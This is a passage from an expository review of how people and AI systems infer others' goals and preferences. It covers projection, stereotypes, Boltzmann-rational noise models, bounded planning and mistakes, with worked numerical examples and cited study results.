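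However, weighing the candidate goals doesn't help much if the list of candidates is poor. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025), a model that handles both images and text watches one to three demonstrations of a task and proposes what the demonstrator intended. Each proposal is a short program, such as one that puts the largest triangle in one corner and the other triangles in another. A planner scores how sensible the demonstration would have been under each proposal, and the model uses the scores to improve its proposals. After three demonstrations of tasks about arranging objects, the programs worked in new scenes 59% of the time, compared with 22% when the model revised its proposals without the planner. Drawing more proposals from the model alone helped little on the hardest tasks, because it rarely produced a plausible one.

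On a real robot, Zandonati and colleagues' method recovered the intention behind three of four tasks from one demonstration. With three demonstrations, it recovered the same three intentions but still missed the fourth. This could happen because the right intention was not among the hypotheses the method considered, or because the planner scored it badly.

Systems differ in how many candidates they keep. *HyperTrace* (2026) describes a system that keeps five hypotheses about a user's preferences and revises or replaces each one as the user chooses between answers. The number can also depend on the situation. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a language model proposes goals for someone steering a robot arm, and the system stops adding them once it estimates that they cover 95% of the possibilities. Many goals are plausible at first, but only a few remain after the user opens the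 oven. If the estimate rests on the model's own proposals, it can't account for goals the model would never suggest. The system also gives each goal a starting weight equal to its share of the proposals, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide by that frequency so that goals proposed more often gain no advantage.

A system also needs to replace hypotheses that have failed. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that tracks four hypotheses about what someone is thinking. When they become too similar, the language model paraphrases them, which doesn't necessarily add a new idea. On questions about a person searching a home, the method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 75% to 78% for beliefs but lowered it from 40% to 38% for goals. When the models also reasoned step by step, the method lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on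 goals from 56% to 43% and raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 29% to 47%. Both models are now old, but these results show that keeping several hypotheses doesn't reliably improve goal inference.

Conversation gives a system more chances to add goals it missed. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) presents a method called GOOD, in which a language model adds, removes and ranks possible goals after each round of dialogue. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* describes tests with simulated users in which GOOD did better at grocery shopping and household tasks than a system that didn't track goals explicitly.

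Gelpí and colleagues warn that language models may propose biased or stereotyped hypotheses, and that these can become entrenched. The hypotheses are then most likely to omit the right explanation for someone whose reasons are unusual for their age or background. If many assistants use the same language model, they may all omit the same explanation, so asking a second assistant would be a poor check.

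Asking the person is a better check, but the form of the question matters. If the assistant asks the woman whether she is travelling for business or on holiday, neither answer is right. An open question about the reason for her trip would let her mention her parent. But an assistant may underestimate the value of asking. The agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much new information would improve its decisions by simulating how its beliefs would change. If it considered only business trips and holidays, it would have little reason to ask, just as the overconfident observer at the street corner had little reason to look again.

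## Guessing a stranger's preferences from oneself or from a group

An observer with a complete list of a person's possible goals or preferences still has to judge how likely each one is before seeing the person act. Suppose a host is planning dinner for a guest he has never met and wonders whether she likes chilli. He could go by whether he likes it himself, or by what people from her region usually eat. Both methods take almost no effort and use real information, but they give wrong answers about different people.

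### A sample of one

In the 1970s, researchers asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students who agreed gave higher estimates of how many other students would agree than those who refused. *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) described this as a bias, since the two groups' estimates can't both be right.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 that the two groups had different evidence, because each student knew one person's choice for certain, namely their own. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, set out the argument using coloured chips drawn from an urn, and it works the same way for chilli. Say the host has no idea how popular chilli is, so he considers every share p of the population, from 0 to 1, equally likely. He likes it himself, which is more probable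 if p is high. Bayes' rule therefore weights each share by 2p, and the average share becomes

∫ p × 2p dp = 2/3

More generally, if he knows the tastes of n people, including himself, and k of them like chilli, the expected share is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

A host who dislikes chilli gets 1/3 from the same formula. The two hosts' estimates differ by 33 percentage points, although neither has made a mistake.

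Now the host who likes chilli learns that 3 of 10 other people like it. Counting himself, k is 4 and n is 11, so his estimate falls to 5/13, or 38%. The host who dislikes it should estimate 4/13, or 31%. If both hosts know the tastes of the same m other people, their estimates should differ by 1/(m + 3), which is about 8 percentage points for ten people and 4 for twenty.

A host who guesses that the guest shares his taste is, in effect, drawing a single sample from the population. If 70% of people like chilli, hosts who guess this way are right 58% of the time on average, like the observer who drew one sample. But each host uses the same sample for every guest, so hosts who like chilli guess correctly for 70% of their guests, while those who dislike it guess correctly for only 30%.

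### How much weight people give themselves

Dawes's argument implies that people should give their own answer the same weight as the answer of any other randomly chosen person. Krueger and Clement tested this on 97 students, who said whether criticism hurt them terribly and estimated how many people would say the same. The students then saw the answer of another student, supposedly picked at random, and estimated again. Their own answer shifted the final estimate by 21 points, compared with 9.5 for the other student's answer.

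In another experiment, 222 students imagined the study with the signs and heard that 1, then 3, then 20 randomly met participants had all agreed to wear one. Before hearing this, students who would have agreed themselves estimated the share of people who would agree at 20 points higher than those who would have refused, a smaller gap than the 33 points Dawes's formula gives. After hearing about all 20 people, the two groups' average estimates were 67% and 52%, a gap of 15 points. By the formula, both should have been above 90%, with a gap of about 4 points. The students' main error was to learn too little from other people. A separate group that imagined drawing 20 blue chips from an urn made the same error to a lesser degree, estimating 84% blue when the formula gives 95%.

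Projection can still improve accuracy. In a third experiment, 122 students estimated how many American adults would agree with 40 statements such as "I like poetry". Their estimates were weakly related to the true figures (a correlation of 0.07), and even that relationship disappeared once Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers. But the students projected too much. By a rough calculation from the published averages, their own answers justified estimates about 6 points higher for statements they agreed with than for the others, but their estimates differed by about 14. Neither warning them about the bias nor showing them the true figure after each estimate reduced it.

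These students had no money at stake, whereas Engelmann and Strobel (2000), in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given*, paid participants for accurate estimates of other people's choices. When participants could see what some of the others had chosen, they gave their own choice too little weight. But Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *The False Consensus Effect*, found that the false consensus effect returned when participants had to make a small effort to retrieve that information.

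Skipping that effort is sometimes reasonable. Suppose the host who likes chilli could find out whether ten other people like it, and his alternative is a dish that half of all people like. If he doesn't check, he serves chilli and has a 66.7% chance of pleasing his guest. If he checks, he switches to the other dish when four or fewer of the ten like chilli, which raises the chance to 69.9%. The gain is small for one guest, but at a wedding with 100 guests, about three more people would enjoy their dinner.

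### Starting from oneself and stopping too soon

One explanation of projection is that people give themselves too much weight. Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004), in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, propose another, in which people start from their own view, adjust it in small steps, and stop at the first answer that seems plausible for the other person. Suppose a host thinks his guest would plausibly rate chilli anywhere from 3 to 6 out of 10. He would guess 6 if his own rating were 9, and 3 if it were 1.

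The first prediction is that people in a hurry will stay closer to their own view. Epley and colleagues gave 96 students background stories that made clear whether a man's phone messages were sincere or sarcastic. The students then judged whether a listener who didn't know the story would hear sarcasm. Those with three seconds to answer expected the listener to hear it in 66% of the messages they knew to be sarcastic and 28% of those they knew to be sincere. For students who took their time, the figures were 50% and 45%, so what they knew had almost no influence on their answers. Hurried students also took longer to answer that the listener would hear the message differently from them (1.01 seconds) than that the listener would hear it the same way (0.82 seconds).

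Rewarding accuracy also improved people's estimates. People who knew which of two cups held Coke and which held Pepsi estimated that 65% of uninformed tasters would be able to tell them apart. Other informed people, who could win a gift certificate for accuracy, estimated 54%, close to the 50% who had managed it in an earlier test.

The most direct evidence for stopping early comes from an experiment in which 78 students judged ambiguous emails. Half estimated how many readers would take each email as sincere, while the others gave the lowest and highest figures they found plausible. The table shows the averages for students who weren't under time pressure.

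| What the students knew | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| The writer was sincere | 78% | 64% to 78% |
| The writer was sarcastic | 61% | 59% to 73% |

Each estimate is at or near the end of its range closest to what the students knew. If the students had continued to the middle of each range, the gap between the two estimates would have shrunk from 17 points to 5. Epley and colleagues argue that a simple weighting error would have put the estimates near the middle.

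These experiments are about what other people would notice or understand, so they are most relevant to the habit of assuming that others know what the observer knows. They don't show that people judge preferences by the same steps. If they do, more facts about his guest would help the host only by narrowing the range of preferences he considers plausible.

### A group as a compressed record

Epley and colleagues expect people to start from themselves less often when they have a ready stereotype of the other person's group. A stereotype compresses information about the group's members. Suppose a manager wants to remember the preferences of 100 colleagues. At 50 bits per person, describing everyone individually takes 5,000 bits. If the colleagues belong to four departments, the manager could instead store one typical description per department and a two-bit department label for each person,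 which takes 4 × 50 + 100 × 2 = 400 bits.

Taylor-Davies and Lucas (2023), in *Balancing utility and cognitive cost in social representation*, simulated a learner that has to decide whom to copy. It does best by copying someone whose tastes resemble its own, so it benefits from knowing what the others like. They scored each way of storing that knowledge by

(1 − λ) × reward − λ × information stored

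where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily storage counts. When λ was low, individual descriptions were always at least as good as group labels, and when it was high, the reverse was true. In between, the better choice depended on the ratio ρ:

ρ = variation within groups / variation between groups

The labels became less useful as ρ rose, because knowing someone's group then reveals less about that person.

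The learner in those simulations had to use either labels or individual descriptions. In *An information bottleneck view of social stereotype use*, Taylor-Davies and Quillien (2025) let the observer combine the two. Their observer sees a person's group and last 15 fruit choices, and has to predict the next choice. As in the box task with the hidden item, a capacity limit restricts how much the observer can record, and the researchers calculated the best record for each limit.

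The observer relied most on group labels when ρ was close to zero and its capacity was moderate. With very little capacity, it recorded almost nothing about either the group or the individual. As capacity grew, it recorded the label first, because with three groups a label takes at most 1.6 bits, and it is very informative about the person when groups differ sharply. The observer recorded as much about the person's own choices only when it had more capacity.

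Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people use stereotypes to save effort or because the stereotypes fit real differences between groups. Both matter in this model. Taylor-Davies and Quillien cite experiments in which people stereotyped more when they had other things to keep in mind, which fits the model's behaviour at moderate capacity. But they didn't test the model on people. One test would be to increase the mental load further, which the model implies should eventually reduce stereotyping.

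In a second set of simulations, the observer met two equally varied groups, one less often than the other. The best record described members of the rarer group in less detail, so they seemed more alike than they were. Psychologists have found a similar bias in people, who tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. In the simulations, the bias was strongest when capacity was fairly low and one group was rare, and it disappeared when the observer met both groups equally often.

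All of this assumes the observer already knows what each group is like. A false stereotype takes as little memory as an accurate one, so the memory saved is not evidence that a stereotype is true.

### What people learn from a choice

A starting guess matters less once the agent has seen the stranger make some choices. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested how people learn from such choices. They gave 85 students 47 cards, each showing which option someone had picked from those on offer. For one group, the options were bags of sweets, and the students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet, X. For the other group, the items were electric shocks, and the students ranked the cards by how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X.

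Choosing a bag with only X over a bag with four other sweets is strong evidence of liking X. Choosing a bag with X and three other sweets over a bag with a single sweet is weak evidence, because almost anyone would do it. Jern and colleagues model this by adding up the values of the items in each bag, assuming Boltzmann-rational choice and applying Bayes' rule. They compared this model with simpler methods. Two of these use only part of Bayes' rule, and two combine up to ten features of the choice, such as how many items the person gave up. The table shows how closely each method's ranking matched the students' average ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

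| Method | Sweets | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Inverting the model of choice | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| How likely the choice would be if the person liked X best | −0.51 | −0.28 |
| How unlikely the choice was overall | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Weighted features, tested on new choices | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Weighted features with a penalty for complexity, tested on new choices | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Both partial methods can treat an uninformative choice as evidence of a preference. If the only bag contains X, someone who likes X best is certain to take it, so the method in the second row counts this as strong evidence even though the person had no alternative. If all four bags contain X, any particular pick is fairly unlikely, so the method in the third row treats the person's pick as informative, although it reveals nothing about whether they like X.

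Simple rules did much better with shocks. A rule using two features matched the average ranking more closely than the full model did, and for 21 of the 39 students in the analysis, one feature was enough. However, the researchers chose the best features after seeing the rankings, and the best single feature varied between students. The feature rules no longer beat the full model at predicting rankings of new choices. Some students may well have used a simple rule for shocks, but the results can't be used to predict which rule a given person will use.

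Simple rules can also conflict. Suppose Lee picks a bag containing X and one other sweet over two other bags of two sweets each, while Rachel picks a bag containing only X over two other bags of one sweet each. Lee gave up more sweets, which suggests that he likes X more, but Rachel's bag held nothing else, which suggests that she does. An older theory based on such rules couldn't determine who likes X more. The full model assigns Rachel a slightly stronger preference, and participants in a second experiment judged the same.

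Jern and colleagues gave participants no reason to think that any sweet was more popular than another, so their experiments don't show where people's starting guesses come from. Jern and colleagues suggest that people may use their own preferences, and cite a 2013 study by Orhun and Urminsky on political candidates. In that study, people's own opinions of the candidates influenced their guesses about other people's opinions, even when those other people had voted differently.

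### Who gets misread

Projection is inaccurate for people who are unlike the observer, so it is least accurate when the observer is unlike most people. In Krueger and Clement's experiment with the 40 statements, students who gave unusual answers projected just as much as the others, so they overestimated agreement with their own views the most.

The error can also affect judgments about values. Ross and colleagues found that people consider a response more revealing of someone's character when it differs from their own. If the guest turns down the chilli, a host who loves it may be more likely than one who dislikes it to decide that she is unadventurous.

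An observer who judges people by their group will misjudge its untypical members. Suppose 80% of people from the guest's region like spicy food, and that people order the kind of food they like three times out of four. An observer who goes only by region will be wrong about the same 20% of people at every meal. If the observer uses the region only as a starting point, each mild dish the guest orders divides the odds that she likes spicy food by three. The probability falls from 80% to 57% after one mild order and to 31% after two.

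An observer who overestimates how uniform the region is will take longer to change its mind. If it starts at 95%, its estimate is still 68% after two mild orders. AI systems face a similar problem when their training averages over many users, since the average may be a poor guide to an unusual user's preferences.

An observer with limited memory could store only a person's group label until that person does something unexpected, then start an individual record. If 100 people from the region each order one meal, 35 will order something mild and get their own record, including 15 of the 20 who dislike spicy food. The other five will order something spicy, so the observer will keep misreading them until they order something mild.

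## Treating a person's mistakes as random noise

An observer who learns from someone's choices has to allow for mistakes. The Boltzmann-rational model treats all mistakes as random noise, and β sets the amount. This saves the observer from modeling how the person thinks, because β and the value of each option are enough to give every choice a probability. The model also covers many kinds of evidence. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) uses it for demonstrations of a task, comparisons between two options and the moment at which someone tells a robot to stop.

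With only two options, the observer can work backwards from how often the person picks each one:

difference in value = ln(share of first option / share of second option) / β

This formula has no term for the difficulty of finding the better option. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) point out in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* that the Boltzmann model makes the probability of a choice depend on its true value, however hard that value is to discover. When a person can't find the better option, an observer using the model therefore takes this as evidence that the person doesn't want it.

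### A preference that isn't there

Suppose a courier eats lunch in a different office building every day. Each building has a snack machine near the entrance and a canteen several corridors away. Even allowing for the walk, lunch in the canteen is worth 3 points more to her. But she plans only a few turns ahead and the canteen is further away than that, so she eats from the machine 8 times in 10.

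An observer who assumes that she can plan the whole route, and who sets β to 1, estimates the difference as ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or 1.39 points in favour of the machine. The true difference is 3 points in favour of the canteen, so the estimate has the wrong sign and is off by 4.39 points.

With β at 5, the estimate shrinks to 1.39 / 5 = 0.28 points. If such a reliable chooser still goes to the canteen 2 times in 10, she must find the two lunches almost equally good. The machine's lunch still has the higher estimated value, as it does for every positive β.

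Whatever the value of β, the estimated difference predicts that the courier will eat from the machine 80% of the time, which is exactly what she does. As with the woman who took the stairs, the observer sees no sign that the estimate is wrong.

Observing her in a building where arrows on the floor lead to the canteen would help, because the arrows make the canteen easier to find but no closer. The food and the walk are the same as before, so an observer who thinks she prefers the machine still expects her in the canteen only 20% of the time. If she is a short-sighted planner who prefers the canteen by 3 points and has a β of 1, she will follow the arrows 95% of the time. One canteen lunch in this building multiplies the odds of short-sighted planning, relative to a preference for the machine, by nearly five, and three in a row multiply them by more than 100.

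Jacob and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar case. An agent in a maze heads for an orange star when the route is easy to work out, and for a blue star when the route to the orange one is just as long but harder to find. They suggest that an assistant who knew this could offer a well-timed hint. For the courier, the hint would be directions to the canteen. An assistant who trusted the Boltzmann estimate would instead direct her to the nearest snack machine.

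### How reliable to assume people are

Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, and they give three proofs that help explain why. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is among those that fit best, whatever β the observer assumes. A higher β makes the observer more confident. But if the person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as β rises. For the courier, a lunch from the machine has a probability of about 5% under the true reward function when β is 1, and about 3 in 10 million when β is 5.

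Suppose the observer assumes that either the canteen or the machine is worth 3 points more, and initially finds the two equally likely. If β is 1, each lunch from the machine multiplies the odds in favour of the machine by e³, or about 20, and each lunch in the canteen divides them by the same number. After ten lunches, eight of them from the machine, the odds are 66 million to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. If β is 0.1, they are only 6 to 1, so the observer still has a reason to ask her. But a low β only delays the mistake, because after 100 lunches in the same proportions these odds also reach 66 million to 1.

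The observer can measure β instead of guessing it. Ghosal and colleagues do this by telling people what to aim for, watching how well they do and choosing the β that makes their behaviour most probable. If the courier were told to reach the canteen in unmarked buildings and managed it 2 times in 10, the best β would be zero, since β can't be negative. The observer would then learn nothing from where she eats lunch in such buildings, which is better than learning something false. But suppose half of the test buildings had arrows on the floor, and she reached the canteen 95% of the time in those. A single β for both kinds of building would be about 0.10, too high for the unmarked buildings and much too low for the marked ones.

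Ghosal and colleagues tested this kind of fitting on simulated people with three biases. Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards, people with an extremal bias paid attention mainly to the most intense moment of an experience, and optimistic people overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β, rather than always setting it to 1, led to better decisions on behalf of people with the myopic and extremal biases, but not the optimistic one. Even where fitting helped, an observer with a correct model of the bias often did much better.

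The biases caused different problems. The β that best described an optimist varied with what the optimist wanted, so a β measured on one task didn't carry over to another. The Boltzmann model could closely fit the behaviour of extremely myopic people, but it could fit about equally well with many different reward functions, so a close fit wasn't evidence that the observer had found the right one.

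β also affects which questions an observer should ask. A demonstration might seem more informative than a comparison between two options, because the person picks it from everything he or she could have done. Ghosal and colleagues found that this holds only when β is high. Unreliable people can go wrong in countless ways during a demonstration, and many of those errors reveal nothing about what they want. In a comparison, the observer can choose two options that are worth telling apart. Underestimating β can therefore do harm too. In one simulation, people were far more reliable at comparing (β = 10) than at demonstrating (β = 0.1), and an observer that assumed a β of 1 for everything chose its questions badly.

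They also ran a small study with seven people, who steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Fitting β separately for each kind of feedback improved what the system learned from the demonstrations but made no difference for the comparisons, which people already answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request. It is less clear how to measure β outside a laboratory, where people have their own aims and may pursue them better or worse than assigned ones.

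Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, go further and set β separately for each answer a person gives. A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the answer, and β is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β drops to one half, and k sets how sharply it drops. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, for example, an answer with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, while one with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05. D depends on the answer and not just on the question, so someone who avoids the trap in a tricky question keeps almost full weight.

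Horter and colleagues report that systems trained this way were less likely to prefer biased answers, even when three-quarters of the training comparisons favoured the biased answer. But they generated those comparisons artificially from test questions with known right answers, such as probability puzzles. Questions about what someone wants have no known right answers, and a language model could easily misclassify an unusual preference as a bias.

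### Temptation and false beliefs

Lowering β makes an observer give less weight to a biased choice, whereas an observer with a model of the bias can learn from that choice. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built models of people who hold false beliefs or give in to temptation. They mention someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. A model could correctly predict each time this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

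One model of temptation uses hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how strongly delay lowers the value. Suppose k is 1, delay is measured in steps, a doughnut is worth 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10, and the café is three steps beyond the doughnut shop. Eight steps before the shop, the doughnut is worth 6 / 9 = 0.67 and the meal 10 / 12 = 0.83, so a walker sets off for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal only 10 / 4 = 2.5.

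What a person does depends on whether they foresee this change. In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice doesn't foresee it. She takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Simply wanting a doughnut doesn't explain this, because another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. Beth does foresee the temptation, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. Under the Boltzmann model, both women just seem bad at choosing routes. With the model that includes temptation, an observer can infer from Alice's walk that she values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

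Evans and colleagues compared the model with people's judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw these routes after learning that the walker knew the area and had chosen the café twice before. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. In the second, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's without that background, and in Beth's case a noodle shop on the way was closed. They gave temptation as an explanation less often than false beliefs or ordinary preferences. For example, Alice might not have known about the closer branch, or Beth might have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The model ranked the explanations similarly.

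In the third experiment, 50 people saw someone choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, by the longer route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, and 54% of participants agreed. With a margin of error of seven percentage points, that result is weak evidence that people infer a preference for the café. It is better evidence that many people don't just count choices, since counting would favour the doughnut shop. A version of the model without temptation did favour the doughnut shop, and had to treat the trip to the café as noise.

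Considering more explanations also creates more ways to choose the wrong one. The courier might avoid the canteen because she thinks it closes before she arrives. Then arrows on the floor wouldn't change what she does, but a notice with the opening hours would. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods from economics and machine learning, notes that researchers have done relatively little work on distinguishing false beliefs from an inability to find the best option.

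### People who plan only part of the way

As with the lettered blocks, assuming that people have a limited planning budget also saves the observer work. A Boltzmann observer may have to solve the whole task for every possible goal before interpreting a single move. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) assume that people search until their budget runs out, follow the plan to the most promising point they found, and then plan again. The size of the budget varies randomly between rounds of planning.

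Their observer keeps ten imagined planners for each goal. It extends an imagined planner's plan only when the real person reaches the end of that plan or departs from it, so it never has to plan for situations that don't come up.

The researchers compared this observer with two Boltzmann observers on four tasks. The standard Boltzmann observer estimated values by sampling situations from the entire task. The other was given in advance the situations that would occur, which no real observer would have, and could concentrate on those. The table shows how often each observer ranked the right goal first after seeing three-quarters of the behaviour, and its average computing time per step.

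| Task (number of goals) | Limited-planner model | Standard Boltzmann | Boltzmann with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi (3) | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Fetching a gem behind locked doors (3) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Spelling a word with blocks (5) | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacking computer servers (20) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

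In the gem and server tasks, the standard Boltzmann observer did no better than chance. But the version with advance knowledge ranked the right goal first more often than the limited-planner model did in all four tasks. The standard observer's main problem was therefore the computation it needed, not the assumption that mistakes are random. On the taxi task, which has only 125 possible situations, the standard observer was faster and more accurate than the limited-planner model.

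Much of the test behaviour came from simulated people who planned exactly as the limited-planner model assumes, which gave that model an advantage. It also did reasonably well on recordings of five real people, ranking the right goal first 79% of the time in the gem task and 73% in the block task.

The treatment of mistakes mattered more when people failed or had to turn back. In a pilot study with eight participants, the limited-planner model's goal estimates correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann observer with advance knowledge. In one case, an agent took a key useful for reaching a yellow gem, then went back for a second key needed for a blue one. The participants switched their guess to the blue gem, but the Boltzmann observer kept a high probability on the yellow one, because under its assumptions people quite often undo a step for no reason.

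### Slips, bad plans and misspelled goals

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extended this model to cover two other kinds of mistake. Besides planning badly, people can make a slip, such as dropping a block in the wrong place, or temporarily confuse their goal with a similar one.

In one experiment, an agent wanted a red gem behind two doors. It used its only key on the first door before collecting the two other keys, and got stuck. Participants recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened. At the same point, the Boltzmann model, which treats mistakes as random noise, lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of a yellow gem the agent could reach without a key. A helper relying on that model would have given up on the right goal when the agent needed help.

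In a task with lettered blocks, an agent that wanted to spell "pear" stacked "paer". Participants guessed "pear" as soon as all four letters were in the tower. The Boltzmann model favoured words like "reap", which take fewer moves to reach from there.

Across 16 scenarios in each task, the extended model's estimates correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 and 0.86, higher than those of the Boltzmann model or of versions that left out one kind of mistake. The samples were small, with 18 people in the first analysis and 27 in the second. The Boltzmann model did slightly better on slips in the gem task, and it matched people well on bad plans in the block task. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that it matched people on bad plans because the agents corrected them within one or two moves, so the mistakes looked much like noise. Random noise is a reasonable description of brief mistakes,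 but it is misleading when one bad decision shapes everything that follows.

People seem to make these allowances without much awareness. When asked afterwards, participants noticed 81% of the mistakes in the gem task and 70% in the block task, but they correctly identified slips in the block task only 20% of the time.

### What a driver leaves out

Some people make mistakes because they don't take everything into account. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulate drivers who cross a grid with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a cone loses 10 and hitting a parked car loses 100. A car on ice slips sideways 40% of the time. Before setting off, each driver chooses which objects to keep in mind. Each object takes up attention, so drivers tend to leave out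 those that hardly affect their plans. They may also habitually ignore a particular kind of object.

One simulated driver tended to ignore ice. In 100 trips, it crossed two icy squares between the cones about equally often. To explain those trips, the researchers used standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that drivers take account of everything. They gave the method the true points for the goal, cones and cars, and let it add bonuses for driving on ice. It could also adjust how randomly the driver behaved and how much later rewards counted.

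Even the best fit was poor. The reconstructed driver mostly used the first icy square and avoided the second, behaved more erratically than the original, and sometimes never reached the goal. A more flexible reward function, with a separate bonus for each square, might have fitted better, but it would have been specific to that layout and little use for predicting the driver's behaviour elsewhere. A bonus for ice also misrepresents the driver, who gains nothing from ice and has merely overlooked it.

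Banerjee and colleagues also showed that an observer can estimate such habits. They simulated 215 drivers in traffic scenes from real roads and recovered each driver's habits of attention from 12 minutes of driving. Each estimate took about three and a half minutes on a laptop, after an hour of preparation on a more powerful machine.

In the grid, habits were harder to infer when ignoring something would be disastrous. A crash loses so many points that even drivers with a habit of ignoring parked cars usually paid attention to them, so their behaviour showed little sign of the habit. The method also assumes that the observer already knows what the drivers want, and the researchers haven't yet tested it on human drivers. It doesn't address the harder case, in which the observer knows neither what people want nor what they overlook.

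### Estimating how far ahead someone plans

Jacob and colleagues try to estimate a person's goals and planning limits together. Their method works with any search procedure that can stop early and still give an answer. A search 20 steps deep passes through every smaller depth, so the observer can record what the person would have done if their planning had stopped at each one. If each extra step of depth takes one unit of work, a single run takes 20 units, whereas separate runs for all 20 depths would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210.

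They first tested this on five simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. The method recovered the depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model's estimates of β did not differ meaningfully between the agents, although one looked 20 times as far ahead as another. The method's remaining errors came from wrong estimates of how much the agents wanted each exit. Knowing how far ahead someone plans is therefore not enough to know what they want, even when the observer's model of planning is exactly right.

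The gains on human data were small. In chess, the method predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for an established method that fits a different setting of the search. It inferred longer searches for stronger players and for players with more time. In a game where one person describes a colour and another picks it out, the method was no more accurate overall than a Boltzmann model. Neither result shows whether the method is better at inferring what people want, because all the chess players wanted to win and all the participants in the colour game wanted their partner to pick the right colour.

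A person's limits can also change. If the courier stayed in one building, she would learn the way to the canteen, and her later lunches would be better evidence of her preferences than her early ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone improve with practice. It proves that some methods can recover preferences in this situation, and that in other cases no method can guarantee it.

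People may also look further ahead at some moments than at others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their method estimates one reward function and trains four simulated decision-makers, each with a different planning depth, to pursue it. It then learns how much weight to give each depth in each situation. The table shows how often several methods correctly predicted people's next action in episodes not used for training.

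| Method | Street | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method with unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies from moment to moment | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation, without inferring rewards | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Most of the improvement over the standard method came from limiting foresight on the street and from letting foresight vary on the highway. Plain imitation predicted actions best, but it gives no estimate of what people want.

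Although the new method made better predictions, its estimate of what people wanted was close to the standard method's. The rewards from the two methods had correlations of about 0.75 and 0.86, not far below the correlations between repeated runs of either method, which ranged from about 0.80 to 0.88. This agreement doesn't prove that either estimate is right, because both methods could make the same mistake. But the new method took at least four times as much computing time for each round of training, and an observer who only needed to know what these people wanted would have gained little from it.

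## Whether a slightly wrong model of a person gives slightly wrong values

All the models of planning described so far simplify how people choose, and future models will too. This is acceptable if a nearly correct model of how someone chooses leads to nearly correct conclusions about what they want. But if a tiny flaw in the model can reverse those conclusions, improving the model may never make them reliable.

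Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a discouraging theorem and an encouraging one. They measure the flaw in the model by its divergence from the person's real behaviour:

D = Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the real probability of action a, q(a) is its probability under the observer's model, and the sum runs over all actions. D is zero when p and q are equal for every action. If a woman picks tea over coffee 60% of the time and the model gives each drink a probability of 50%, D is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.02.

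### One misleading choice

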